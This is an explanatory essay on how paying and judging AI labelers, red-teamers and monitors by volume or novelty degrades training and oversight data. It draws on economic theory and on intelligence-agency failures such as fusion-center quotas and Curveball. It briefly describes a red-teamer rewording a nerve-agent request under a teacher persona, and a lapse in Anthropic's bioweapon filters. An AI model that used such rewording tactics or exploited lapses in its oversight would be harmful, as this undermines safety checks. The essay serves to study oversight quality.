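# How the way people are paid and judged distorts the human data used to train and oversee AI

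## What human data does AI oversight depend on, and who is paid to produce it?

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots in stages. A model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. In the next stage, called post-training, the developer adjusts it to answer questions helpfully, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Post-training relies heavily on human judgment. People decide which of two answers is better, whether an answer is safe, or what a good legal memo must contain. Others attack the model to find its failures, or read samples of what it does once the public is using it. Most are paid, and some never learn which company they are working for. The developer receives a click, a score or a transcript, and can seldom tell from it how much thought the person gave the task.

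AI developers share this difficulty with much older institutions. A *collector* is anyone paid or judged for supplying information that others rely on. Intelligence officers who file reports from abroad are collectors, and so are the labelers, red-teamers and monitors that AI developers depend on.

### Three jobs

A labeler rates, compares, corrects or writes the examples that developers use to train or test a model. In the classic task, the preference comparison, a labeler judges which of two model answers to the same prompt is better. In a typical version, used in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), each of 33 labelers saw a conversation and two possible replies, chose A, B or neither, and then marked whether the chosen reply was a little or much better.

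A red-teamer tries to make an AI system fail so that the developer can record the failure and fix it. One might spend an hour posing as a chemistry teacher and rewording a request for a nerve agent to see whether the model refuses or reveals something, then submit the transcript with a note on what worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists such "adversarial testing" among the jobs the company uses outside workers for, along with preference selection and safety evaluation.

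A monitor reviews an AI system's outputs or actions and decides which to flag or block. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's account of people who moderate chatbot answers around the clock. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. Anthropic later had one of its own models scan everything people had typed there in that time, and the scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts picked at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Software did nearly all of the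 sorting, so the final conclusion about roughly 133 million exchanges relied on how carefully a few people read 92 transcripts.

### From a click to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit over a small stain. Answer A explains the difference between damage and ordinary wear in four sentences, and adds that the rules depend on where the tenant lives. Answer B is a page long, sounds more confident, and cites a law that does not exist. A labeler will pick A if they look up the law but could easily pick B if they only skim the answers.

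The platform stores the prompt, the two answers and the choice. The finished chatbot will mostly write answers that nobody has compared, so the developer needs a way to extend these choices to new text. For that it trains a reward model: a model that learns from preference comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer, and that then serves to train another model. The reward model gives any answer a number, its reward, written r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

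P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. With each comparison, training slightly adjusts the reward model's internal settings so that the formula gives a higher probability to the choices labelers made. If the labeler picked B in the deposit example, the adjustment raises B's reward relative to A's, and it also tends to favor other answers that resemble B.

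In the last step, the chatbot writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization, but they need the same labels. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that developers of preference and reward models assume, mostly without noticing, that each label is a random draw from what people in general prefer. This can be true only if the labeler gave both answers real attention.

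### What people still supply

Much training no longer uses preference comparisons. When a program can check the result, for example by compiling code and running its tests, a model can learn by trial and error without a person judging each attempt. Developers also use written principles and automatic filters. Anthropic's report on content moderation at Claude.ai describes training that combines human feedback with prompt classifiers and a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave.

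Someone still has to write the tasks that are graded automatically. Barber and Denain described these tasks in an early 2026 newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell them training tasks. Each task consists of a prompt and a grader. The grader is often a set of software tests, or a language model that scores the answer against a rubric (a written list of what a good answer must contain). People who know the field write much of this material, and most tasks sell for between $200 and $2,000. One company estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a badly built task can waste more money than it cost to buy. One interviewee also pointed out that programs that pass the same software tests can differ greatly in how well they are designed.

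Rubrics matter most where no such test exists. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in fields such as financial analysis and advertising. One of these professionals, a former content writer given the pseudonym Katya, joined a project on which several hundred people made up questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

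A preference comparison is one record among very many, but a single rubric may score 64 or 128 attempts at the same task, and the model is trained on those scores. A well-paid expert who writes one rubric carelessly can therefore affect training more than someone who makes one careless comparison.

Developers also still use the older kinds of work. Anthropic still listed preference selection in September 2026, and the 133 million exchanges on its feedback platforms came from roughly 50,000 people, an average of about 2,700 each. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of those people could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than rating a fixed set of answers.

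### Vendors, platforms and pay

Companies known as vendors recruit workers for AI developers, hand out tasks and check the results. Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing are among the best known. They present themselves as a sort of Uber for AI-training talent, according to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025). Some developers also build training tasks in-house, to avoid the vendors' margins and keep their own priorities secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that vendors "have the guys", meaning that they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire.

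Several companies can stand between a worker and the company that uses her work. Katya answered a LinkedIn advertisement from a firm called Crossing Hurdles, which led her to Mercor, where an AI program interviewed her. Her contract required monitoring software on her computer. Her managers called the company that would use her work "the client" and never named it. The project stopped two days after she started.

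According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), these workers include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who do this work in the evening, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages a little over $130 per person.

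Advertised rates for AI training work vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering attorneys $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in early December 2026. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform that offered US residents $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and another that offered them $24 for work in the same fields.

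Actual earnings can be quite different from advertised pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. About a quarter also spent more than eight hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks to appear, and only 30% of respondents said they were paid for such time. Someone with the median wage and paid hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns under $12 per hour at the computer. Both organizations campaign on these conditions, and 160 people cannot represent the whole workforce, but the survey includes workers whom the advertisements for $400 lawyers leave out.

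Several payment schemes exist side by side, often within one chain:

- *By the hour.* This is how most of the advertised jobs above state their pay.
- *By the item.* Small online tasks have long paid a fixed sum each. Developers also buy training tasks at a price per task, so a vendor's income may follow a count even where its workers earn an hourly wage.
- *Bonuses.* The company checks some of the work and pays extra for good results. Liu and colleagues analyze two simple versions, a fixed bonus for passing a threshold and pay that rises in proportion to measured quality.
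- *Prizes and bounties.* The company Prime Intellect offers bounties for finished training environments, the simulated settings in which models practice tasks.
- *Quotas and time targets.* Some platforms attach an expected completion time to each task. More than half of the surveyed workers who had such targets felt that they were often too short to do the task accurately.

### Moral hazard, volume and novelty

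Economists call it moral hazard when a worker can put in less effort because the buyer cannot see how hard they work. In Liu and colleagues' model, the company offers a contract, and the labeler then chooses any level of quality between 0 and 1. Higher quality takes more effort, and the company cannot observe the labeler's choice directly.

A labeler's work is harder to check when the task is comparing replies by preference than when it is, say, naming the animal in a photograph. Preference comparisons usually have no correct answer to check against, since two careful people may prefer different replies. The finished chatbot's performance also doesn't show how well any one labeler worked, because developers learn it late and measure it in dozens of ways, and it reflects everybody's labels at once.

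A volume reward is pay, promotion or continued work that depends on how many items a collector delivers. Payment per label is the obvious example, but hourly work can include one too. If a platform expects ten minutes per task and gives the next project to those who keep up, a labeler who spends twenty minutes looking up a landlord law risks losing that project. The journalist Josh Dzieza wrote in a feature for The Verge, excerpted by Longreads, that earnings depend on moving fast and on each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics". Work can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with performance. A screenwriter whose account appears on Longreads went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and every dismissal was abrupt. People in that position have good reason to finish as many tasks as they can while the work lasts.

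A novelty reward is pay or recognition that depends on an item being new, surprising or alarming. Examples include a bounty paid only to the first person to report a given attack on a model, and praise for a monitor who catches something dramatic. These rewards need not reduce effort, but they may lead a red-teamer to work hard at finding whatever counts as new.

### Bad data with other causes

Labels also go wrong or differ for reasons unrelated to pay. Dsouza and Kovatchev recruited labelers from a graduate computer science course, gave them an hour of training and had two people judge each of 720 pairs of replies. The two made the same choice 59% of the time. In 19% of cases they picked opposite replies, and in the rest one of them had no preference. Individual students were also inconsistent. When they scored the replies one at a time, their scores implied the same choice as their direct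 comparison only 60% of the time. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so much of this is probably honest disagreement, but the figures alone can't rule out carelessness by bored students.

Lack of skill is another cause. In the survey of US data workers, 87% said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained to do. Someone who cannot tell a real statute from an invented one will mislabel the deposit example however hard they try, and higher pay will not help unless it attracts more skilled workers or pays for time to learn.

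A saboteur, by contrast, wants a particular wrong result. Theorists have modeled labelers who misreport to pull a developer's conclusions toward their own interests. Hiring practices leave some room for this. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet its feedback workers, and conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of them. Anthropic was worried about access to unfiltered models, but someone who wanted to corrupt the data could have been hired the same way.

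These causes are difficult to tell apart from the labels alone, as a simple model from Liu and colleagues shows. In the model, a labeler either reads a pair carefully and reports a real preference or tosses a coin. Suppose 90% of careful readers would choose A. If labelers toss the coin half the time, A gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 70% of the votes, the same result as when everyone reads carefully and 70% prefer A. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets, but the rate alone doesn't show how much of the noise comes from labelers saving effort. Blaming all of it on pay would exaggerate the problem, and filtering it all out would discard the views of careful readers who were in the minority. Better evidence comes from changing how workers are paid while keeping the workers and the task as similar as possible.

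## Why does rewarding what can be counted reduce what cannot?

Economic theory predicts how a change in pay should affect this kind of work, and the idea behind the theory began as a complaint about managers. Steven Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1975, updated 1995) collects cases of organizations that pay for one behavior while hoping for another.

In a case similar to data labeling, a large American insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. This count mostly caught underpayments, because policyholders who received too little complained loudly, while those who received too much often kept quiet. Clerks frequently couldn't tell from a doctor's statement which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within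 two days, which the company also tracked. New clerks soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", and overpaid rather than risk a complaint.

Some of Kerr's other evidence is weaker. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incompetent and $125 for judging them competent. In 1993, 570 of 598 completed proceedings ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees are hard to defend, but these figures can't show that the fees changed any verdicts, because most of the people who reached a hearing may really have been incapacitated.

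Kerr blamed much of the problem on managers' preference for simple, objective numbers and on some parts of a job being easier to see than others. This explains why paying for A may fail to produce B, but not why the employer ends up with less B than before.

### The multitask model

In the usual economic model of moral hazard, the worker makes one hidden choice, such as the labeler's level of commitment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025). *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who makes several choices at once. Teachers, for example, divide their time between the basic skills that standardized tests cover and qualities the tests miss, such as curiosity and clear writing. Pay tied to test scores may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to focus on the skills that are tested.

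In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides attention between a part of the job that the employer can measure and a part that it can't. For a labeler, the measurable part might be getting through comparisons, and the other part reading the answers closely. Pay is a fixed amount plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured output. How tiring the work is depends only on the total attention it takes, not on how the worker divides it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people work willingly up to some point and need extra pay only to go beyond it.

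If α is zero, the worker puts in as much effort as they are willing to give and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can get careful reading just by asking for it. If α is above zero, a minute spent on the measured part earns money, while a minute of careful reading is just as tiring and earns nothing. The worker moves every minute to the measured part, and also works longer, until the extra pay no longer makes up for the extra fatigue. If the job has no value without some of the unmeasured part, the employer now pays more for worthless work. A fixed wage is then the best contract, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why homeowners rarely put bonuses for finishing on time into renovation contracts, although delays infuriate them. A contractor hurrying to finish on time has less time for detail and advice.

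That version is extreme because the worker moves all their attention at the slightest reward. When the shift is gradual, the best rate is

α = (B1 − d × B2) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more attention to the measured part, and B2 is the same for the unmeasured part. The letter d stands for how much attention the worker takes from the unmeasured part for each extra unit given to the measured part. The numerator is therefore the value of the attention the reward adds to the measured part minus the value of the attention it takes from the unmeasured part. The denominator lowers the rate when the worker dislikes risk (r), the measure is noisy (σ²) or effort responds little to pay (k).

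If both kinds of attention are worth $1 a unit, and each extra unit of the measured kind displaces half a unit of the unmeasured kind, the top line comes to 50 cents. If the unmeasured kind is worth $2 a unit, the top line is zero. Above $2, the best rate is negative, and the employer would ideally pay less for higher measured output. In jobs where the two kinds of attention support each other, the displacement d is negative, and rewarding the measured kind increases both.

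### A careful hour and a quick hour

Take a labeler who earns $1 for each preference comparison. A careful comparison takes 6 minutes and is right 90% of the time. A quick one takes 2 minutes and is right 60% of the time, a little better than a coin toss. ("Right" here means that the label matches the choice a labeler would make after reading both answers properly.)

Information theory offers a way to compare the two hours. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one and errors are independent, a label that is right with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, where

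H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. A label that is always right carries one bit, and a label chosen by coin toss carries none. In total, n labels carry n(1 − H(p)) bits.

| In one hour | Careful | Quick |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 10 | 30 |
| Labeler's pay | $10 | $30 |
| Right labels | 9 | 18 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 |
| Information | 5.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
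| Cost per bit | $1.88 | about $34 |

The quick labeler produces and earns three times as much as the careful one but gives the developer about a sixth of the information. The quick labeler also produces twice as many right labels in an hour, but nobody can tell them from the 12 wrong ones. About 40 quick labelers would have to vote on the same pair for the majority to be right 90% of the time, which would cost $40, while one careful labeler is right as often for $1.

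These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how much accuracy the labeler loses by hurrying. If quick labels were right 80% of the time, an hour of quick work would yield 8.3 bits, and the developer would do better to encourage speed. The two approaches break even when quick labels are right about 74% of the time. Paying by the item therefore suits tasks like naming the animal in a photograph, where a second look rarely changes the answer. It is much riskier when the choice between two long answers depends on whether a cited law exists.

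An hourly wage would remove the labeler's reason to rush, but also a reason to work at all. Most labelers work at home, where they can do something else during paid hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted that employers would rely more on performance pay for home workers for this kind of reason. They also treated rules and restrictions as a substitute for performance pay, which fits the monitoring software that Katya, the former content writer, had to install. Employers can use such software to check that someone is at the computer, but can't easily use it to tell whether they are thinking about the answer on the screen.

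### When quality survives

The model assumes that nobody will notice poor quality, or that the worker won't deal with the employer again. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, looked for a workplace where that was nearly true. They found five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian that made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. Managers there inspected quality lightly and didn't trace a faulty unit back to the person who had made it. Hong and colleagues offered workers bonuses for output worth about 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit. Among the 126 workers, hourly output rose 16.2% and the defect rate rose 72.4%. (A rare defect can become 72% more common and still be rare.)

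Quality fell mainly among workers whose base pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose 29% and their defect rate rose 97%. Workers already on piece rates raised output by only 3.7%, with no statistically significant change in defects. The version Hong and colleagues published in 2018 reports the same contrast. According to the model, the piece-rate workers had little speed left to gain because they had already traded care for speed. A developer that adds a small bonus to an existing payment per label might likewise see no further harm and wrongly conclude that paying per label is harmless.

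Earlier studies had mostly found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues think this is because managers in those studies could usually see quality, even if they didn't pay for it. In an earlier experiment in one of the same five factories, Hossain and List gave bonuses for output on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality didn't fall. In another experiment, referees for an economics journal received payment for submitting their reports on time. They became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, didn't get worse. Their anonymous reports to the authors got slightly shorter.

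Labelers are often more like the anonymous referee than the long-term employee. Someone like Katya, on a short project for an unnamed client, has little reputation to protect with that client, although the vendor's own checks may still matter to her.

Workers may also care about quality for its own sake. Kerr accepted that some employees will do a job well without any reward, but called their employer "only a fortunate bystander". In the worked example, a conscientious labeler gives up $20 an hour, two thirds of what they could earn. Some people will do that, and presumably more would if they had to give up less. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr's article, criticizes research on accounting and control for treating measurement and pay as enough to get the behavior an employer wants, and for neglecting the other tools companies use. In the Fujian factories, one such tool,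 an encouraging letter with no money attached, raised output by 9%, and the effect lasted throughout the experiment.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, who earns strong performance pay, and the rest to another, who earns a steadier wage. A developer could separate transcription from judging legal advice in this way. But the same person has to supply both the speed and the care in a single comparison, and Holmstrom and Milgrom noted the same limit for piece rates in manufacturing.

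### Who stays and who leaves

Pay affects who takes a labeling job and who keeps it, as well as how each person works. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, as it moved its installers from hourly wages to about $20 per unit, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. In the 1996 paper, output per worker rose 36% (44% in the version published in 2000), while the same individuals installed only about 20% more than before. Lazear attributes part of the remaining gain to productive installers staying longer and to better recruits.

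The sorting is clearer in sick leave. Paid sick hours fell by almost 60%, but individual workers took practically the same amount of sick leave as before. The hours fell because the workers most likely to take sick leave had left and Safelite had hired people less likely to take it.

Safelite also protected quality. An installer who broke a windshield had to replace it in their own time and pay for the glass. Under another arrangement, a randomly chosen colleague did the repair unpaid, and colleagues put pressure on anyone who caused too many repairs. Lazear's data therefore show that productive workers stayed, but not that careful workers left. That careful labelers would leave is a prediction, which depends on their being slower and having better options elsewhere.

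Suppose five careful and five quick labelers from the example work on the same project. In an hour they produce 50 careful labels and 150 quick ones, so three quarters of the data is already quick work, and 67.5% of the labels are right. If other online work pays $15 an hour, the careful labelers, who earn $10, leave, and the quick ones, who earn $30, stay. Accuracy falls to 60%, although no individual has lowered their standards. If the developer then switches to an hourly wage, only the five quick labelers will be there to receive it.

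### Rewards for novelty

Rewarding novelty can distort the work of even those people who take their time. The buyer can see fairly quickly that a report is new or alarming. It takes longer to find out whether the report is true and how often the problem occurs, and a collector who earns nothing for finding out has less reason to try.

Suppose someone reports a surprising flaw in a system, and reports of this kind are true 60% of the time. A second person tests the flaw with a method that gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the test confirms the flaw, the probability that it is real rises to 93%. If the test finds nothing, the probability falls to 14%. The second person has told the buyer more than the first did, but earns nothing if the buyer pays only for new findings.

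Null results, meaning tests that find nothing, also go unreported. If 20 people separately try a trick that doesn't work, and each has a 5% chance of a fluke that looks like success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them gets a fluke. Anyone who does can sell it as a success, while the others move on without writing anything down, so the buyer's records show the success but none of the failures.

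Paying for each new finding also encourages people to divide one finding into several. If five wordings trigger the same flaw and each report earns $500, reporting them separately earns $2,500, while one report explaining the underlying flaw earns $500. The buyer may then fix the five wordings and leave the flaw in place. Rewards that grow with the size of a discovery can also cause delay. Kerr pointed to American rules that gave whistleblowers up to 30% of the value of a fraud, so an employee who knew of one could gain by letting it grow, though Kerr named nobody who had done so.

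Buyers still have a sensible reason to reward novelty. A developer that paid in full for every copy of a known attack would soon receive hundreds of them. But a rule that pays only for the first report can treat a badly needed confirmation as a useless repeat.

Two familiar laws describe what happens when people use a number to make decisions. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Twice as many labels means twice as much information as long as all labelers work carefully. But in the worked example, paying by the label triples the count and cuts the information by more than 80%. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that relying heavily on a number in social decisions also tends to corrupt the activity the number is supposed to track,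 as when careful labelers leave a project. Both laws describe tendencies, and there are exceptions, such as Safelite, which paid by the windshield and still got useful work because its installers had to deal with the ones that broke.

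## What happened when intelligence agencies rewarded the number or drama of reports?

Unlike Safelite's installers, an intelligence officer seldom has to deal with bad work again. The officer sends a report to headquarters, where strangers read it weeks or months later, and most of them never learn whether it was true. But they can easily count an officer's reports, and they notice the ones that get a strong reaction.

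Intelligence agencies keep most records of how they judge their officers secret. The best public account of rewarding people for the number of reports they produce concerns a domestic US program, and it exists because a Senate subcommittee wanted to know what the program had achieved.

### Fusion centers and the daily quota

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, official investigators concluded that American agencies had failed to share what they knew. States and cities then set up fusion centers, offices where local police and federal officials pool information about terrorism and other crimes. State and local governments own and run the centers, while the federal Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gives them grants and posts intelligence officers there. By 2012 there were 72 centers, according to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel’s criticisms*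 (2012).

A report usually began with something small, such as a traffic stop or a call about a stranger taking photographs. A DHS officer who decided that the rest of the government needed to know about it wrote a draft. Staff in Washington reviewed the draft and either canceled it or published it to other agencies, but not to the public. An FBI analyst who received the report could open an inquiry, add it to a file, send back a comment or ignore it.

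The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined this system in *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers* (2012). It found that reports officers, the DHS staff who turned raw information into drafts, had a daily quota. Managers used spreadsheets to compare output from year to year but had no similar review of quality. Officers who repeatedly filed useless or possibly unlawful drafts faced no reprimand. DHS tracked federal spending on the centers less carefully than it tracked reports, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

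These officers were salaried rather than paid by the report, but the number of reports still mattered because their managers looked at it. An officer who spent the morning checking a tip had less to show for it than one who wrote the tip up unchecked. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that when only reports are counted, officers will shift effort from checking tips to writing them up.

### What a year of drafts contained

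The subcommittee's investigators reviewed the 610 draft reports that DHS officers at fusion centers filed between April 2009 and April 2010. DHS never published 188 of them (31%), often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Only 17% of the published reports, or about 12% of all the drafts, had any recorded use or response.

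One of the canceled drafts described two men in a fishing boat on a reservoir at the Mexican border who had avoided eye contact with officials. A reviewer conceded that this might indicate something abnormal, but thought nobody should have put the draft forward. On a production spreadsheet, the draft would have counted as much as a report that exposed a smuggling ring.

Duplicate reports also counted. Of the 94 reports the subcommittee found with some connection to possible terrorism, more than a quarter appeared to repeat what the FBI was already sharing through a faster system, and one drew on a months-old Justice Department press release.

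The true rate of use was probably higher than 17%, because busy readers may use a report without telling its writer. Some reports also become useful only when a second one arrives about the same person. But DHS had no better figure of its own, and an agency that doesn't know which reports its readers use can't tell its officers what to write more of.

It is also hard to say how much of the waste came from the quota. DHS required only about a week of training before sending intelligence officers to the centers, and poorly trained officers will write poor drafts under any system of rewards. If one officer at each of the 72 centers had filed a report every working day, DHS would have received some 18,000 drafts in a year, but it received only 610. The quota can therefore have applied to only a few of the people who supplied the centers' reports, or for only part of the period. The subcommittee's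 evidence shows that DHS measured volume and got a lot of poor reports, as the theory predicts. But without a comparison group of officers who had no quota, the subcommittee couldn't determine how many of those reports better measures would have prevented.

In 2009, DHS added a check on quality by sending officers' completed drafts through a longer review that covered privacy and civil liberties. The review kept most of the troubling drafts from leaving the department, but it also delayed reports by months.

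The 610 drafts arrived at a rate of about 47 a month. If reviewers could handle only 36 a month (an invented figure), the backlog would grow by 11 a month. After six months, a new draft would have 66 others ahead of it and wait nearly two months, whether it was good or bad. The officer who filed the fishing report lost nothing by taking up the reviewers' time, but colleagues with urgent reports had to wait behind it.

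The subcommittee also learned of a proposal to judge reports by what readers did with them, but DHS never put it into practice. It would have given officers a reason to ask what the FBI already knew before writing. It would also have required readers to send in evaluations, which is extra work for which they get no credit.

### What the defenders answered

DHS called the subcommittee's findings out of date and misleading on the day they appeared. Two days later a spokesman added that the investigators had relied on limited data from two to three years earlier and had refused to review relevant intelligence. He also said DHS had fixed many of the problems before the investigation began. Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, objected that investigators had looked at raw reports without reading the finished analyses that officials in Washington made from them.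 Government Executive reported that he also credited the centers with hundreds of tips and leads that fed current FBI investigations. Police organizations complained that the subcommittee judged the centers on terrorism when most of them deal with all kinds of crime.

The complaint about scope is fair. The subcommittee's harshest finding, which The Washington Times (2012) quoted, was that no center had made a "clear and unique" contribution that helped catch a terrorist or disrupt a plot. Few offices of any kind could pass that test, since most investigations draw on several sources. But the subcommittee also examined the success stories that DHS put forward and found that they were not always accurate.

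None of these replies disputes how DHS had judged its reports officers, and some use the same kind of measure. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run a Justice Department program on suspicious activity reports, told Government Executive that in the previous year the centers had helped produce some 25,000 fully vetted reports and train some 250,000 police officers. Vetting is a check on quality, so this number is better than a raw count of drafts, but it doesn't show what anybody did with the reports. O'Reilly accepted some of the subcommittee's observations but thought it had lacked a valid baseline. He had a point, because it is hard to say how bad 17% is without knowing how often readers respond to reports from other agencies.

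### One source, almost a hundred reports

The number of reports from the fusion centers was misleading because many of them contained little information. Report counts were also misleading before the Iraq war, when a large number of reports came from only a few people.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly judged, with "high confidence", that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found neither. The *Case Study* of Iraq (2005) by the WMD Commission, which the President appointed, traces most of the error to an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* explains that Germany's intelligence service controlled him and passed what he said to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a Pentagon agency. The Germans would not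 let Americans question him directly. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA sent out almost 100 reports of what he had told the Germans.

Three other people appeared to back Curveball up, with one report each:

| Source | Reports on mobile facilities | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA declared them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took it back in October 2003, but nobody recalled or corrected it |
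| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts used his report again from July |
| A fourth source | 1 | It also proved unreliable, and the details remain classified |

A hundred reports from one person are only slightly better evidence than one. Suppose a reader initially thinks Iraq is as likely to have mobile laboratories as not, and that a source like Curveball is three times as likely to describe them if they exist as if they don't. After hearing one such source, the reader should put the probability at 75%. Three independent sources multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and raise the probability to 96%. A hundred reports from one source leave it close to 75%, because a person who invented the first report can invent the other 99. Comparing the reports may help a little, since liars can contradict themselves.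 A reader who mistook ten of the reports for ten independent sources would put the odds that the laboratories exist at 59,049 to 1.

Official language about Iraq's biological weapons became steadily more certain while the main source stayed the same. In December 2000, analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had made biological agents, and warned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, a CIA center judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three such agents. In September 2002, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production. By then, officials had dropped the words "single source," which would have been useful to the senators.

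The President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles that the President receives each morning, made matters worse. The WMD Commission observed that a "daily drumbeat" of articles on one topic looks like confirmation even when every article comes from the same source. The articles were too short to include doubts, and the headlines left even less room for them. The Commission also found that the articles often did not indicate how uncertain their judgments were, and that some used information from a known fabricator after the DIA had issued its warning.

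Drama seems to have played a part here. In a passage quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the Commission describes the daily reports as "selling" intelligence to keep "the First Customer" interested. A writer who needs the President's attention again tomorrow has something like a reward for novelty, even if no contract mentions it. But the Commission inferred this from the articles and did not measure what happened to writers who produced duller ones.

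Agencies passed on their sources' claims more reliably than their doubts about those sources. After the October 2002 judgment, some CIA officers came to seriously doubt Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell was then preparing a speech to the United Nations and trying to remove anything questionable from it, but nobody told him about those doubts, or that the DIA had declared the exile group's source a fabricator almost a year earlier. In February 2003 Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had biological weapons, a claim that the National Security Archive traces mainly to Curveball.

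After the invasion of Iraq, soldiers found two trailers, and officials showed Curveball photographs of them. He pointed out parts similar to those he had described, which briefly seemed to confirm his story. A CIA assessment in May 2003 called the trailers probable weapons plants, but investigators later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen.

The Commission blamed DIA officers who had failed to vet Curveball, a critical source, analysts who trusted him because his stories fitted what they already believed, and managers who kept quiet about his flaws. It did not blame a quota, so the case is better evidence of how volume hides dependence on one source than of how quotas affect collectors. The Commission also found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments. The Carnegie Endowment was unconvinced, and pointed to a lawsuit in which a CIA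 analyst alleged that superiors had removed him for refusing to falsify his reporting. Carnegie acknowledged that the allegation might be false, but thought the Commission should at least have mentioned it.

The Curveball case also shows a weakness in the proposal, which DHS did not use, to judge reports by how much readers used them. By that measure, Curveball's reports would have ranked among the best the DIA ever sent out, because they reached senior policymakers within months and changed a national estimate. Readers can tell whether a report is useful to them, but they may find a false report very useful if they already believe what it says.

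The Commission's remedies put more weight on checking. One would require agencies to recall or reissue a report when its source turns out to be a fabricator, so that analysts stop citing it. The WMD Commission's *Collection* chapter also noted that no central authority held the agencies that gathered intelligence accountable for its quality. It proposed boards of analysts and collectors that would decide what information the government lacked and then assess whether collectors had supplied it, so collectors would get no credit for more reports from one source when a question needed a second.

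### Recruits on paper

Officers who recruit spies abroad face a similar temptation, according to Reuel Marc Gerecht, who served in the CIA's Directorate of Operations. He charged that officers there exaggerated their recruitments. An officer can report a foreign official as a recruited agent when the official has only gossiped a little over lunch. The officer's superiors may never meet the official, and they also benefit from a longer list of agents.

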